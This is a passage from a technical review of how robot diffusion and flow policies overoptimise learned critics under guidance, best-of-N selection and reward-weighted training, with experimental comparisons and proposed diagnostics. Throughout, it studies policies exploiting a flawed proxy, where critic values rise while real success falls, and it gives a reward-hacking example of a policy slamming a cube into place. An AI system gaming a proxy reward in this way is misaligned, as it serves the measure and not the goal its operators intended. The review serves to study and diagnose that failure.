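In practice, the network may not produce the requested advantage. On 20 simulated tasks, Zhou and Levine found that changing the requested advantage altered an ordinary conditioned policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Their own sampler uses the difference between conditioning on a high advantage and on a low one. This does target the exponential tilt, so the tilt's peak and decline should return.

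### Errors outside the data

The worked example assumed a parabola. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) derives a similar trade-off for a diffusion model that learns from data. Yuan, Huang and colleagues fit a reward function to a small labelled dataset, use it to label a much larger one, train a diffusion model conditioned on those labels, and then sample from the model conditioned on a target reward y.

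Their main theorem assumes that the data follow a Gaussian distribution on a flat d-dimensional subspace of a larger space. The true reward is linear along the subspace, with a penalty for leaving it. The model has to learn where the subspace is, and any error in its direction puts samples further off the subspace the further out the model samples. The bound on the average distance from the subspace contains the factor √(y²/c + d), where y is the target reward and c is a constant. This factor barely changes when y is small and grows roughly in proportion to y when y is large.

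The gap between the requested reward and the true reward is at most the sum of three errors:

- The reward-estimation error grows with the target and shrinks as the labelled dataset grows.
- The error within the subspace comes from the diffusion model's imperfect fit. In a special case where the data's covariance is known, the bound on it rises linearly with y while y is below d, and quadratically above d.
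- The off-support error is the average penalty for leaving the subspace.

Subtracting a quadratic error from a linear target gives a curve with the same shape as a − a²/4. The error terms are upper limits, so they allow the true reward to decline but don't prove that it will. In the paper's simulation, with a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, the true reward followed the target at first and then fell as the samples moved off the subspace. A later analysis, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), does not use a separate reward estimate, but its guarantee still weakens as the requested distribution moves away from the data.

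The theory's subspace assumption fits action chunks fairly well. A chunk of fifty commands for a seven-jointed arm contains 350 numbers, and smooth, feasible movements occupy a small part of the space of possible chunks. A chunk outside that part might require a joint to jump between one command and the next. But feasible movements don't form a flat subspace, and the theory treats each sample on its own, without accounting for later states.

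Gao, Schulman and Hilton offer experimental evidence rather than a theorem, and they attribute overoptimisation mainly to the same mechanism, reward models that fail outside their training distribution. They found that reinforcement learning follows a different curve from best-of-N, d(c₁ − c₂ log d), and uses far more KL divergence for the same change in reward. A limit in nats that suits one method therefore shouldn't be reused for another. In their runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point without raising the true reward at a given distance.

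Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with open language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their best-of-N runs ended at about 8.4 nats, while some reinforcement learning runs passed 150 nats. Both experiments score single responses against a fixed proxy, so the shapes of the curves are more likely than the numbers to carry over to robots.

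More data should move the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy within K nats of the reference, whose proxy comes from M pairwise comparisons, can gain at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

in true reward. Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra pressure can't raise the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's part of it by about 40% when p is near 1. In their language-model tests, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward followed √(log M) closely, although plain log M fitted almost as well. The proof assumes that responses have independent Gaussian rewards. Neighbouring robot actions have similar rewards, so a critic may learn more from each example than this limit suggests.

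### A prediction for each method

- Gradient guidance should raise true reward and then lower it as the guidance weight grows, with no floor, because the gradient can push a chunk past anything in the data. The decline may start earlier than the nominal weight implies, and it can occur even with an accurate critic.
- Classifier-free guidance on a requested advantage should level off as the weight rises, and do harm mainly when the request is too high. With a yes-or-no label, any decline at high weights would point to the sampler's extrapolation.
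- Best-of-N should help at the small N used on robots and decline only slowly beyond that. Each chunk should look plausible by itself, so failures should come from states where the critic is wrong, and more often in long episodes.
- Reward-weighted training should reach a plateau. Pushing harder should make results vary more from run to run and reduce the diversity of actions, but a steady fall should appear only if the dataset contains actions that the critic overrates.
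- Training through critic gradients should fail soonest and furthest when the imitation loss is weak. In the worked example without such a loss, a grows without limit. The critic's predicted values should keep climbing while measured success drops.
- Policy-gradient reinforcement learning in a simulator should keep improving on the simulator's own reward, because new attempts correct errors about the actions it tries. Its failures should appear in whatever the reward formula or the simulated physics leaves out. Small updates don't prevent this, because successive tilts add up: ten rounds at w = 0.5 take the arm to w = 5 and a true reward of −1.5.

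## Experiments that raise guidance strength on a frozen policy

Guidance is the easiest method to test for overoptimisation because researchers can train the policy and the critic once, freeze both, and rerun them on the same tasks with different guidance weights. Any change in success comes from how strongly the sampler favours high critic values. The worked example predicts that success will rise and then fall as the weight increases.

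### How Q-Guided Flow steers a policy

Zhou and colleagues built Q-Guided Flow (QGF) from two networks that they train separately. One is a flow policy that imitates the dataset. The other is a critic that learns by implicit Q-learning, a method that uses only recorded actions. At run time, the sampler goes through three operations at each of its ten steps:

1. Estimate the finished chunk by following the policy's velocity in one jump: â = aₜ + (1 − t)·v(aₜ, t, s).
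2. Compute the critic's gradient at that estimate: g = ∇Q(s, â).
3. Take the usual step with the gradient added: a ← aₜ + δ·(v(aₜ, t, s) + w·g).

Setting the guidance weight w to zero gives back the reference policy.

The method takes two shortcuts. Early in sampling, the single jump is a crude guess at the finished chunk. And because the sampler moves the noisy chunk aₜ and not the estimate â, the chain rule says to multiply g by the derivative of â with respect to aₜ. QGF leaves this derivative out. Zhou and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

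- The noisy-action gradient takes ∇Q at aₜ itself, as if it were a finished chunk.
- Full backpropagation runs all the remaining sampling steps, scores the result, and carries the gradient back through every step.
- A noise-aware critic takes the noisy chunk and the noise level as inputs and learns to predict the value of the clean chunk.
- The jump with derivative is QGF with the missing derivative restored.

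Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks. The main comparison uses four groups of tasks, in which a robot arm rearranges three or four cubes, solves a puzzle by pressing buttons, or handles several objects in one scene. Each group has five tasks and a dataset of 100 million recorded steps, and the policy generates chunks of five actions. All methods used the same critic. The researchers chose each method's guidance weight on two of the five tasks in a group, then ran all five with ten random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column averages the four groups.

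| Gradient used | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy-action gradient | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Full backpropagation | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| Noise-aware critic | 37.1 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 85.9 | 42.3 |
| Jump with derivative | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| QGF | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |

The crudest version of the one-jump method did best, and full backpropagation, the most mathematically faithful method, did worst. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues slightly perturbed the noisy chunk and measured how much each gradient changed direction. QGF's gradient changed least. The derivative seems to be the main source of the instability, because success returned to QGF's level when they shrank the derivative toward the identity matrix, or kept its rotation and discarded its scaling.

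They also ran the remaining sampling steps in full, still without the derivative, and this did worse than the single jump. They suggest that the full run ties the chunk to everything in the dataset, whereas the jump lets guidance steer more freely among the dataset's solutions. On these tasks, the jump's tendency to average two possible routes apparently did less harm than the instability of the more exact gradients.

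### Higher critic values with lower success

Zhou and colleagues also recorded the critic's value for the finished chunks, averaged over the 20 tasks. They used best-of-N as a baseline because it finds high-value chunks among those the reference policy can produce by itself. QGF came close to best-of-N's value, most of the other gradients fell further below it, and the noisy-action gradient exceeded it.

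They then measured how far each method's action chunks lay from the nearest chunk in the dataset and from the chunk that best-of-N would have picked. The noisy-action gradient had the highest critic values, but its chunks were furthest away on both measures, and it succeeded less often than QGF.

Here Q was higher but success was lower, so the critic must have overrated the action chunks. An inaccurate sampler can't explain this pattern by itself, because a sampler that misses the best action ends up with a lower Q, as in Zhou and colleagues' one-dimensional example. The result is the clearest sign in the guidance experiments that a diffusion policy has exploited its critic.

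The drop in performance was moderate, though. The noisy-action gradient's average of 43.8% was above that of full backpropagation, whose chunks had lower critic values, although Zhou and colleagues say the noisy-action gradient performs poorly. In a second experiment, where the robot had to reach a requested goal, the noisy-action gradient beat QGF on the easiest of five groups of tasks and did worse on the harder ones. The table omits the unguided policy, so it doesn't show whether exploiting the critic made the robot perform worse than plain imitation.

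### What happened as the weight rose

In the weight sweep, Zhou and colleagues kept the QGF gradient and changed only the guidance weight w. On most tasks, success rose sharply as w increased. When w became too large, success could fall again, which they attribute to actions leaving the range of the dataset. The prediction that success rises and then falls therefore holds for gradient guidance, though the fall did not occur on every task.

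The best guidance weight ranged from 0.02 for the puzzle to 0.12, the largest value tried, for the scene tasks. The best weights were 3 to 12 times smaller when guidance was combined with picking the best of several guided chunks, as one would expect if both methods add to the same total pressure on the critic.

Guidance can make up for a weak policy. QGF performed about equally well when Zhou and colleagues trained the reference policy on a quarter of the data and left the critic unchanged. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) took a frozen policy that imitated its data badly and applied a variant of QGF that smooths the critic's gradient over the chunk and fixes the gradient's size. On four groups of simulated movement tasks, the average return rose from 58 without guidance to 630 with it. Like the smaller image generator in Hong and colleagues' experiments, a policy that starts out poor can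 gain a great deal even from a flawed critic, so large gains are little evidence of how the critic would behave under stronger guidance.

### Adjoint Guidance Flow and the width of the useful range

Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, compared how several guidance methods respond to the same range of weights. They also proposed a method of their own, AGF, which treats guidance as a control problem. At each sampling step, the sampler may add a push uₜ to the policy's velocity. The pushes should raise the value of the finished chunk a₁ as much as possible, but large pushes carry a penalty:

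maximise Q(s, a₁) − (1/2β) ∫ ‖uₜ‖² dt

The solution sets each push to β times the gradient of Q(s, a₁) with respect to the current noisy chunk, taken through all the remaining steps. This is essentially the full-backpropagation gradient that performed badly for Zhou and colleagues. Kim and colleagues make it usable by averaging the derivative over four slightly different noisy chunks at every step. They then train a small network to predict the averaged gradient. This network replaces the critic at run time, which makes each guidance step 3.6 times faster than in QGF.

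Their main sweep used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites of ten. They ran each task 50 times from the same starting conditions for every method. To make guidance weights comparable, they scaled each method's guidance by the size of the policy's own velocity, then tried weights from 0.25 to 4.0.

The jump with derivative gave no consistent gain at any weight. QGF's average gain peaked at a weight of 1 and fluctuated on either side. AGF improved on the unguided policy across the whole range, and its average gain was highest at 4.0, the largest weight in the sweep. AGF therefore works over a wider range of weights than QGF, but overoptimisation might still reduce its success at untested weights such as 6 or 10.

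Equal weights also may not raise the critic's value, Q, equally, even after the scaling. A smoother gradient might raise Q more slowly, so AGF could seem safe at a given weight because it has raised Q less, just as slow-learning image methods seem safe at a given training step. Plotting success against Q would settle this.

With one well-chosen weight per suite, the two methods were nearly equal. AGF raised success by 3.6 percentage points over the unguided policy across the 40 LIBERO tasks, and its lead over QGF was 0.7 points, which is well within chance. The difference appeared when Kim and colleagues chose the weight on nine tasks and applied it to the tenth:

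| LIBERO suite | Unguided | QGF, weight from same tasks | QGF, weight from other tasks | AGF, weight from other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 76.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Object | 89.6 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| Spatial | 71.6 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 74.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 33.6 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 33.6 |

On the last two suites, QGF did slightly worse than no guidance when its weight came from other tasks. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so a gap of two points could be chance. Still, the table suggests that a weight can help some tasks and hurt others in the same suite. In that case, the peak of a curve averaged over tasks reflects a compromise between them, as the theory predicts. AGF's weight from simulation also transferred better to a physical robot than QGF's did.

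### Classifier-free guidance and a weight that should not matter

Classifier-free guidance never computes a critic gradient, so it can't climb a false peak in the critic directly. Frans and colleagues call their version CFGRL and describe it as policy improvement. They consider policies of the form

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × f(A(s,a))^w

where f is any function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage A rises. The exponential tilt is one case, and the guarantee of improvement with exact advantages holds for every such f. Frans and colleagues report that in practice a higher weight produces "stronger policies up to a divergence point".

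With the yes-or-no label, f is 1 for actions with a non-negative advantage and 0 for all others. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the guidance weight should make no difference. The ideal policy is always the reference policy with its below-average actions removed.

The gains at higher weights probably come from how guidance treats noisy chunks. Unlike a finished action, which either qualifies or doesn't, a half-denoised chunk could still become either kind. Suppose one noisy chunk has a 60% chance of becoming a qualifying action and another has a 90% chance. The exact sampler would favour the second by a factor of 1.5. At w = 3, the guided sampler cubes both probabilities and favours the second by a factor of 3.4. It therefore avoids borderline cases and moves deeper into the region of good actions, which helps if the best actions lie far from the borderline. With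 a large enough weight, the sampler moves past the good examples and outside the range of the data.

CFGRL uses the critic only to label recorded actions as good or bad. A wrong label can mislead the policy, but CFGRL never computes the critic's values for unseen actions, so overestimates of them don't affect the guidance. A fall in performance at high guidance weights would then come mostly from the sampler's extrapolation.

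The best evidence for this comes from experiments without any critic. Frans and colleagues also trained policies to imitate recorded actions given the goal that the robot later reached. Here f, the probability of reaching the goal after an action, varies continuously, so the weight w does matter in theory. At w = 1, the policy is ordinary goal-conditioned imitation. Raising w to 3 increased success from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a task where an arm moves a cube using camera images.

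Success declined beyond a certain guidance weight on some of the 17 tasks in the full sweep. One version applied guidance at w = 3 to both a high-level policy, which chose intermediate goals, and a low-level policy, which pursued them. This helped on most tasks, but success in a large maze fell from 75% to 57%. A decline under stronger guidance is therefore not enough to show that a policy has exploited a critic, since it can also happen without one.

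### Asking for an advantage and maximising it

A yes-or-no label discards most of what the critic has learned. An obvious alternative is to train the policy on the advantage itself, then ask for a high one. But as Zhou and Levine showed, guidance then matches the requested advantage y instead of maximising it. In their Gaussian analysis, the guidance term for an action with advantage A is

((y − A)/σ²) × ∇A

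where ∇A is the direction in which the advantage increases. The push therefore reverses once the action is better than requested.

Their method, Advantage Guidance, makes two requests, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋, and subtracts the second guidance term from the first. The two A terms cancel:

((y₊ − A)/σ²) × ∇A − ((y₋ − A)/σ²) × ∇A = ((y₊ − y₋)/σ²) × ∇A

The remaining push points toward a higher advantage, however good the action already is. With a weight w, this gives the exponential tilt with 1/β = w(y₊ − y₋)/σ². The sampler doesn't use the critic gradient, because it gets the direction from the difference between two outputs of the policy network.

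This works only if the requested advantage changes the network's output, and after ordinary training it had little effect. In Zhou and Levine's tests on 20 tasks, a policy trained in the usual way had the same success rate at every requested advantage. A transformer more than twice the size did no better. One cause is that the dataset usually has only one action for each state, so it contains few examples of how the action should change with the advantage. Zhou and Levine therefore sample seven more actions per state from the reference policy and score them with the critic. They also keep the reference policy's velocity fixed as a base and train a separate network to supply only the correction that depends on the advantage. The extra actions reintroduce some risk because the critic has to score actions outside the dataset, although they come from a policy that imitates the data.

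Zhou and Levine tested the method on smaller OGBench datasets and on OCBench, a benchmark whose recordings imitate human demonstrations. These recordings mostly show successful attempts and cover a narrower range of situations. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | OGBench, four groups | OCBench, six tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QGF | 59 | 56 |
| CFGRL | 45 | 69 |
| Requested advantage, ordinary training | 47 | 56 |
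| Advantage Guidance | 67 | 83 |

The results support two of the theoretical predictions. When Zhou and Levine used their improved network but requested only a single high advantage, success fell sharply on every OCBench task once the request became too high. On OGBench, success fell less, except on the hardest puzzle. Subtracting the low request gave better results on OCBench, where high advantages are rare in the data. But performance under the exponential tilt should also peak and then decline, and Zhou and Levine report that too large a weight usually reduces performance.

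QGF did better than CFGRL on OGBench and worse on OCBench. It may have scored poorly on OCBench because the sweep of guidance weights stopped too early. On five of the six OCBench tasks, QGF's best weight was 0.32, the largest that Zhou and Levine tried. This is evidence against the explanation that critic gradients become misleading when the data are narrow, because a smaller weight should have done better if the policy had been exploiting the critic.

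### Guided plans that the robot cannot follow

Janner, Du and colleagues introduced Diffuser, one of the first guided diffusion controllers, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). It denoises a whole plan at once rather than just an action chunk. The plan contains the robot's predicted state and action at every future step. A second network estimates the plan's return, and the gradient of that estimate guides the denoising. The robot executes the first action and then plans again.

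Guidance can make a plan physically impossible, a problem that has no equivalent for a single action. The plan contains predicted states, and nothing in the sampling forces each state to be reachable from the one before. Strong guidance toward high return can therefore produce a route that passes through a wall or skips part of a maze. The return estimate is high because the route takes an impossible shortcut. When the robot tries to follow the plan, its actual states diverge from the planned ones within a few steps.

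Lee and Choi (2025) attribute infeasible plans mainly to inaccurate guidance during sampling. Their correction, LoMAP, finds similar plans in the dataset, fits a low-dimensional subspace to them, and projects the guided plan back onto it at each step. This is consistent with *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, where a higher target reward moves samples off the subspace that holds the data. Planning over whole trajectories also takes a lot of compute. Frans and colleagues note that the network in one such planner was about 100 times as large as theirs. The recent guidance studies mostly work with action chunks instead.

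### The four tests applied to guidance

The held-out test gives a positive result for the noisy-action gradient, which produced higher critic values but lower success than QGF. However, the test compares two gradients rather than two strengths of the same gradient. The weight sweeps show success rising and sometimes falling, but they plot only success. Recording the critic's value at each weight would show whether the critic still predicted improvement after success had peaked.

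The evidence on the departure test again comes from the noisy-action gradient, whose action chunks were furthest from the dataset. The researchers attribute the decline at large weights in QGF and CFGRL to actions leaving the data, but they did not measure this across the sweep. It would be easy to check, since Zhou and colleagues already have a nearest-neighbour measure.

None of these studies compares action diversity across guidance weights. If the single jump in QGF works by choosing among the dataset's solutions, as Zhou and colleagues suspect, diversity should fall as the weight rises. This loss of diversity could be harmless on a benchmark where the chosen solution always works.

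The recurrence test requires someone to watch the failed attempts, because an average success rate can't distinguish a robot that repeats one overrated grasp from one that fails in many different ways. Researchers won't know whether strong guidance produces a characteristic artefact, like the over-saturated colours in images, until they examine failures at guidance weights above the best one.

Benchmark sweeps also often end before the decline begins. In Zhou and Levine's OCBench experiments, the best CFGRL weight was the largest tested on three of the six tasks, and the best Advantage Guidance weight was the largest tested on two. Researchers run these sweeps to find a good setting, so they have little reason to continue far past it.

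The tasks also make reward hacking hard to observe. OGBench and LIBERO define success by the final state the simulator records, such as whether a cube is in the right place, and the critic learns to predict that same outcome. The experiments can therefore reveal errors in the critic but not a badly chosen reward. For example, a policy that slams the cube into position counts as a success at every guidance weight.

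## Experiments that pick the best of several sampled actions

Best-of-N improved performance in most experiments, as the theory predicts for the small N that is practical on robots. In one experiment, however, picking the best of four samples cut average success from 75% to about 4%. This happened even though the robot only executes chunks that the frozen policy generated by itself, which seems a gentler use of the critic than gradient guidance.

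### A collapse at four samples

Kim and colleagues observed this collapse when they used best-of-N as a baseline for AGF. Their policy was MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model with 5.5 billion parameters. They tested it on LIBERO-Pro, which repeats the four LIBERO suites under one unchanged condition, named Clean, and four altered ones.

The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 500 attempts. The critic's lead, which Kim and colleagues call the apparent advantage, is the chosen chunk's score minus the mean score of all N candidates.

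| Suite | No selection | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Critic's lead at N = 4, 8, 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to overoptimisation. In their account, the critic is reliable only where it had many training attempts, and taking the maximum over more samples increasingly favours unusual chunks that the critic happens to overrate. They also ruled out some simple mistakes. The critic was the same checkpoint they used for guidance, the ranking wasn't reversed, and the samples were independent.

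The growing gap between the critic's best score and its average score is weak evidence for this account. The gap widens with the number of samples for any scorer, even a random number generator. If the scores are normally distributed, going from 4 samples to 16 multiplies the gap by 1.72. In the four suites it grew by factors of 1.58 to 1.99, so a good critic could have produced much the same numbers, and only the success rates are evidence that something went wrong.

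Those rates also lack the initial rise that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in language models, though Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows a curve that falls from the start. If success also falls at N = 2, which Kim and colleagues did not test, the critic's scores were misleading even for choosing between two actions, and a smaller N would not fix the problem.

### What it takes to lose this much success

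If the robot picked one of the four chunks at random, it would be following the original policy, so success on the Goal suite would stay near 75%. A critic whose scores were unrelated to the chunks' quality would therefore do no harm. Selection lowers success only if the critic tends to rank chunks higher when they are less likely to succeed.

Even a perfectly wrong ranking wouldn't explain the drop in success if failures came from isolated bad chunks. Suppose one bad chunk ruins an attempt and every other chunk leaves the robot's chances unchanged. If the critic always picked the worst of four samples, an attempt would succeed only if all four were acceptable at every decision, so a success rate of S would fall to S⁴. MolmoAct2 succeeded in 97.2% of attempts without selection in the Clean condition, so its rate would fall to 0.972⁴, or 89%, but the measured rate with selection was 8.2%.

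The harm must therefore have built up over several chunks that were each fairly harmless. The cause may be a small but consistent bias in the critic. For example, it may slightly overrate chunks that keep the gripper a little too high. Without selection, the robot executes a mix of these and lower chunks and still reaches the object, but with selection it takes a high chunk every time and may never get there.

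Another possibility is that the robot keeps switching between plans. If routes to the left and right of an obstacle have nearly equal scores, the critic may pick a different side at each decision. But a policy that draws fresh noise for every chunk can change sides even without selection, so this explanation requires selection to make the switching worse.

Kim and colleagues say that each episode's seed fixed the initial action noise, so the policy may have reused one noise vector throughout each attempt in the unselected runs. This might have kept it on a consistent route, whereas best-of-N drew new noise for every candidate. If so, even a random choice among four chunks could reduce success. A run with random choice would settle the question, but they don't report one.

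Kim and colleagues also argue that the critic can't be bad in general, because it guided the same policy effectively. But guidance raised average success across the five conditions only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.1% with QGF and 76.2% with AGF, at guidance weights chosen by their results on the same tasks. The absence of a collapse is more informative than these gains, since it suggests that the critic's local gradients did less harm than its ranking of separate candidates.

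### Recognising success and ranking actions

The paper's check of critic quality used 1,200 LIBERO attempts. The critic gave higher values to successful attempts than to failed ones, and its values rose as successful attempts progressed. A critic can do this by recognising from the images how far the task has got. In best-of-N, all the candidates start from the same images, so the critic has to rank them by their actions alone, which the check doesn't test.

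*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) shows in a small controlled problem that selecting actions by a critic's score can raise the score while the true value falls. Each action moves a point on a plane, and a formula gives the action's exact value. The experiment compares four critics trained with the same data and budget. Three use contrastive scores, which measure how well a state and action match a goal. The fourth learns from the reward and its own estimate for the next state.

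As the number of candidates grew, the selected score rose for all three contrastive critics, but the exact value of the selected action fell. Normalising the score did not prevent this. The fourth critic kept choosing actions close to the best available. The best action was always inside the range of the data, so the failure did not depend on the data missing it.

This doesn't directly explain MolmoAct2, whose critic learned by a rule like the fourth critic's. But it shows that selection can do harm from the start when a critic's score measures something other than an action's value, and why a critic needs testing on actions from the same state.

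### Experiments in which selection helps

Kim and colleagues used the same critic design with two other policies, and neither collapsed as MolmoAct2 did. With SmolVLA on the ordinary LIBERO suites, using the best N for each suite raised average success from 67.9% to 68.4%. With π0.5, a successor to π0, success on 18 tasks from the RoboCasa kitchen benchmark rose from 44.0% to 45.6%. They chose N by its results on the same tasks, so gains this small could be due to chance.

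Zhou and colleagues found a clearer benefit from more samples. On the 20 OGBench tasks from their main guidance comparison, best-of-4 did worse than QGF and best-of-16 did slightly better, so success was still rising between 4 and 16 samples. Best-of-4 on chunks already guided by QGF matched best-of-16 on unguided chunks. The main drawback of best-of-N was the computation required, since it runs the whole sampling process for every candidate.

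Selection also helps when the original policy rarely succeeds. In *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows*, Ha, Lee and Park (2026) use the critic to choose a proposed action and a second flow network to adjust it. They tested one to eight proposals and found gains from choosing between as few as two. Selection alone improved on the original policy but did much worse than adjusting a single proposal. A robot that can only select can't take a better action that is close to the proposals but not among them.

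Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) ran the longest sweep of N, in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They kept π0.5 frozen and trained a critic for MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark in which a robot picks up household objects. The original policy succeeded about 30% of the time. On four tasks, each with its own critic and three training seeds, the success rate generally rose as N increased from 2 to 32. The average was highest at 32, but only slightly higher than at 8 and 16.

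Since 32 was also the largest number of samples tried, the sweep doesn't show where a decline would begin. Robots are unlikely to use many more than that because each decision would take too long. One decision took 146 milliseconds with a single sample, 233 with 8 and 511 with 32. Korniak and colleagues suggest 8 for a physical robot.

| Policy and benchmark | Success without selection | Data behind the critic | Effect of selection |
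| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MolmoAct2, LIBERO-Pro | 75.0% | Attempts by the policy | Collapse at N = 4, worse at 8 and 16 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 67.9% | Attempts by the policy | Gain of 0.5 points |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 44.0% | Attempts by the policy | Gain of 1.6 points |
| π0.5, MolmoSpaces | About 30% | Repeated rounds of attempts made with selection | Gain that levels off after N = 8 |
| Flow policy, OGBench | Not reported | 100 million recorded steps per group of tasks | Better at N = 16 than at N = 4 |

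### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The critic's training rule is an unlikely explanation. Both Kim and colleagues and Korniak and colleagues train the critic to estimate the value of taking the chosen chunk and then following the data-collecting policy. Both also score candidates cautiously. Kim and colleagues average the scores of ten critics and subtract half the standard deviation, while Korniak and colleagues take the lowest score in an ensemble. Zhou and colleagues take the lower of two scores, but their implicit Q-learning critic estimates a higher value, that of following the better actions in the dataset.

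The critics differ more in their inputs and amount of training. Kim and colleagues train image encoders for each task and update the critic 10,000 times. Korniak and colleagues feed their critic features from π0.5 itself and update it 10,000 times in each of ten rounds for a single task. Such details affect selection. Adding residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network, raised their success rate by more than 10 points, while too many updates sometimes lowered it. But SmolVLA's critic was built and trained the same way as MolmoAct2's without a collapse, so these choices can't fully explain the collapse with MolmoAct2.

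Policy quality might matter because a policy that nearly always succeeds gives the critic few failures to learn from. Most of its sampled chunks are also good enough that they differ little in quality, so the critic's ranking will mostly reflect its own errors. This explanation fits the Clean condition, but success rates alone don't predict where selection fails. SmolVLA succeeded 89.6% of the time on the Object suite and still gained a percentage point from selection. MolmoAct2 succeeded only 23.0% of the time when LIBERO-Pro changed the objects' positions, and selection cut this to 1.2%.

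Data coverage is the best-supported explanation, although the direct evidence comes from a different policy. Korniak and colleagues trained critics on one, four or eight kinds of object, then tested best-of-32 on eight new kinds. Best-of-32 succeeded less often than the original policy when the critic had trained on one or four kinds, and more often when the critic had trained on eight. The policy was frozen throughout, so the loss came from the critic's choices. A critic whose training data has too little variety can therefore do worse than random choice.

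For MolmoAct2, the gap in the critic's training data would have to be in the actions, because Kim and colleagues trained a separate critic for each task. Unfamiliar images are also an unlikely cause, because performance collapsed in the unchanged Clean condition too. Each critic learned from attempts in which the robot executed whatever the policy sampled, so its training data may not include what happens when, at every decision, the robot executes the chunk the critic scores highest.

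Korniak and colleagues' procedure provides this experience. In each of ten rounds, the robot makes 20 attempts per task using best-of-32, and the critic then trains on the results. If the critic overrates a hesitant movement, the robot tries it and fails, and the critic trains on that failure. In a separate test on LIBERO, Korniak and colleagues divided the same amount of data and training into different numbers of rounds. More rounds gave modestly better results than one long collection phase. Repeated correction probably helps, but the test doesn't show that a lack of it would cause a collapse.

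Zhou and colleagues used no such correction and still gained from more samples. Their datasets of 100 million steps may have covered enough good and bad actions to make the correction unnecessary. When they trained the critic on half or a quarter of the data, QGF got worse on some tasks. They did not repeat this test with best-of-N, so their results don't show whether less data would move the peak to a smaller N or remove the initial gain.

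### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment needs no new training. Researchers could rerun MolmoAct2 with four sampled action chunks per decision and execute one at random, then repeat the run with the lowest-scored chunk. If random choice also caused a collapse, the problem would be the sampling, not the critic. If random choice kept success near 75% and the lowest-scored chunk did even better, the critic's ranking would be informative but reversed. If both the highest- and lowest-scored chunks failed, consistently favouring either high or low scores would be enough to cause harm.

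A second experiment would test the ranking one decision at a time. Researchers could save simulator states during ordinary attempts, run each of the four candidate chunks from the same saved state, and let the original policy finish. Repeating this many times would give each chunk's actual success rate to compare with the critic's ranking. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* uses restored simulator states in a similar way. If the critic ranked single chunks correctly but repeated selection still failed, the cause would be how the choices combine, for instance if the robot kept switching between plans. Recordings of the failed attempts would help show whether the robot switches plans or pauses in the same place every time.

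To test coverage, researchers could add attempts made with best-of-4 to MolmoAct2's data, retrain the critic and measure success again. They would also need to train a control critic with the same number of additional attempts from the unselected policy, because more data of any kind might help. If success recovered only with the first critic, the original data would have lacked attempts that used the critic's selections. If it recovered with both, the original dataset would have been too small. If it recovered with neither, the remaining possible causes would be the critic's inputs and something particular to MolmoAct2's actions, so the next step would be to give MolmoAct2 the critic design that worked for π0.5.

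## Offline training: reward weighting compared with critic gradients

Guidance and best-of-N favour actions with high critic values at inference time and leave the policy unchanged. Offline training builds the same preference into the policy. Reward-weighted training copies recorded actions, so in theory it should level off. Training through critic gradients can move the policy beyond those actions, and should fail early and steeply when the imitation loss is weak.

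### Copying the better actions more strongly

Reward-weighted training of a flow policy adds one factor to the imitation loss. With a₁ as the recorded chunk, a₀ as the random vector and aₜ as their mixture, the loss is

L = E[ exp(A(s,a₁)/β) · ‖v(aₜ, t, s) − (a₁ − a₀)‖² ]

A recorded chunk with a factor of 5 has the same effect as five copies of it in the dataset. The network therefore learns to imitate a dataset in which good chunks are common and bad ones rare. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the result is exactly the exponential tilt. The method also doesn't need a gradient at a half-denoised chunk, which was the main difficulty for guidance.

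The factor grows quickly as β shrinks. Frans and colleagues tried values of 1/β from 1 to 30. Suppose one chunk's advantage is 0.3 higher than every other chunk's. At 1/β = 1 its weight is 1.35 times theirs, and at 30 it is about 8,100 times theirs. In a training batch of 256 chunks, that chunk would have 97% of the total weight at 1/β = 30, and the network would learn almost nothing from the other 255.

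Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* that, in practice, the training loss can explode and a few high-return samples dominate what the policy learns. Engineers usually respond by capping the weights or keeping 1/β small, which also limits the improvement. The policy also loses diversity because it copies fewer and fewer of the recorded actions. If it then generates its own data for another round of weighting, it loses still more diversity, since actions that have disappeared from the samples can't regain weight.

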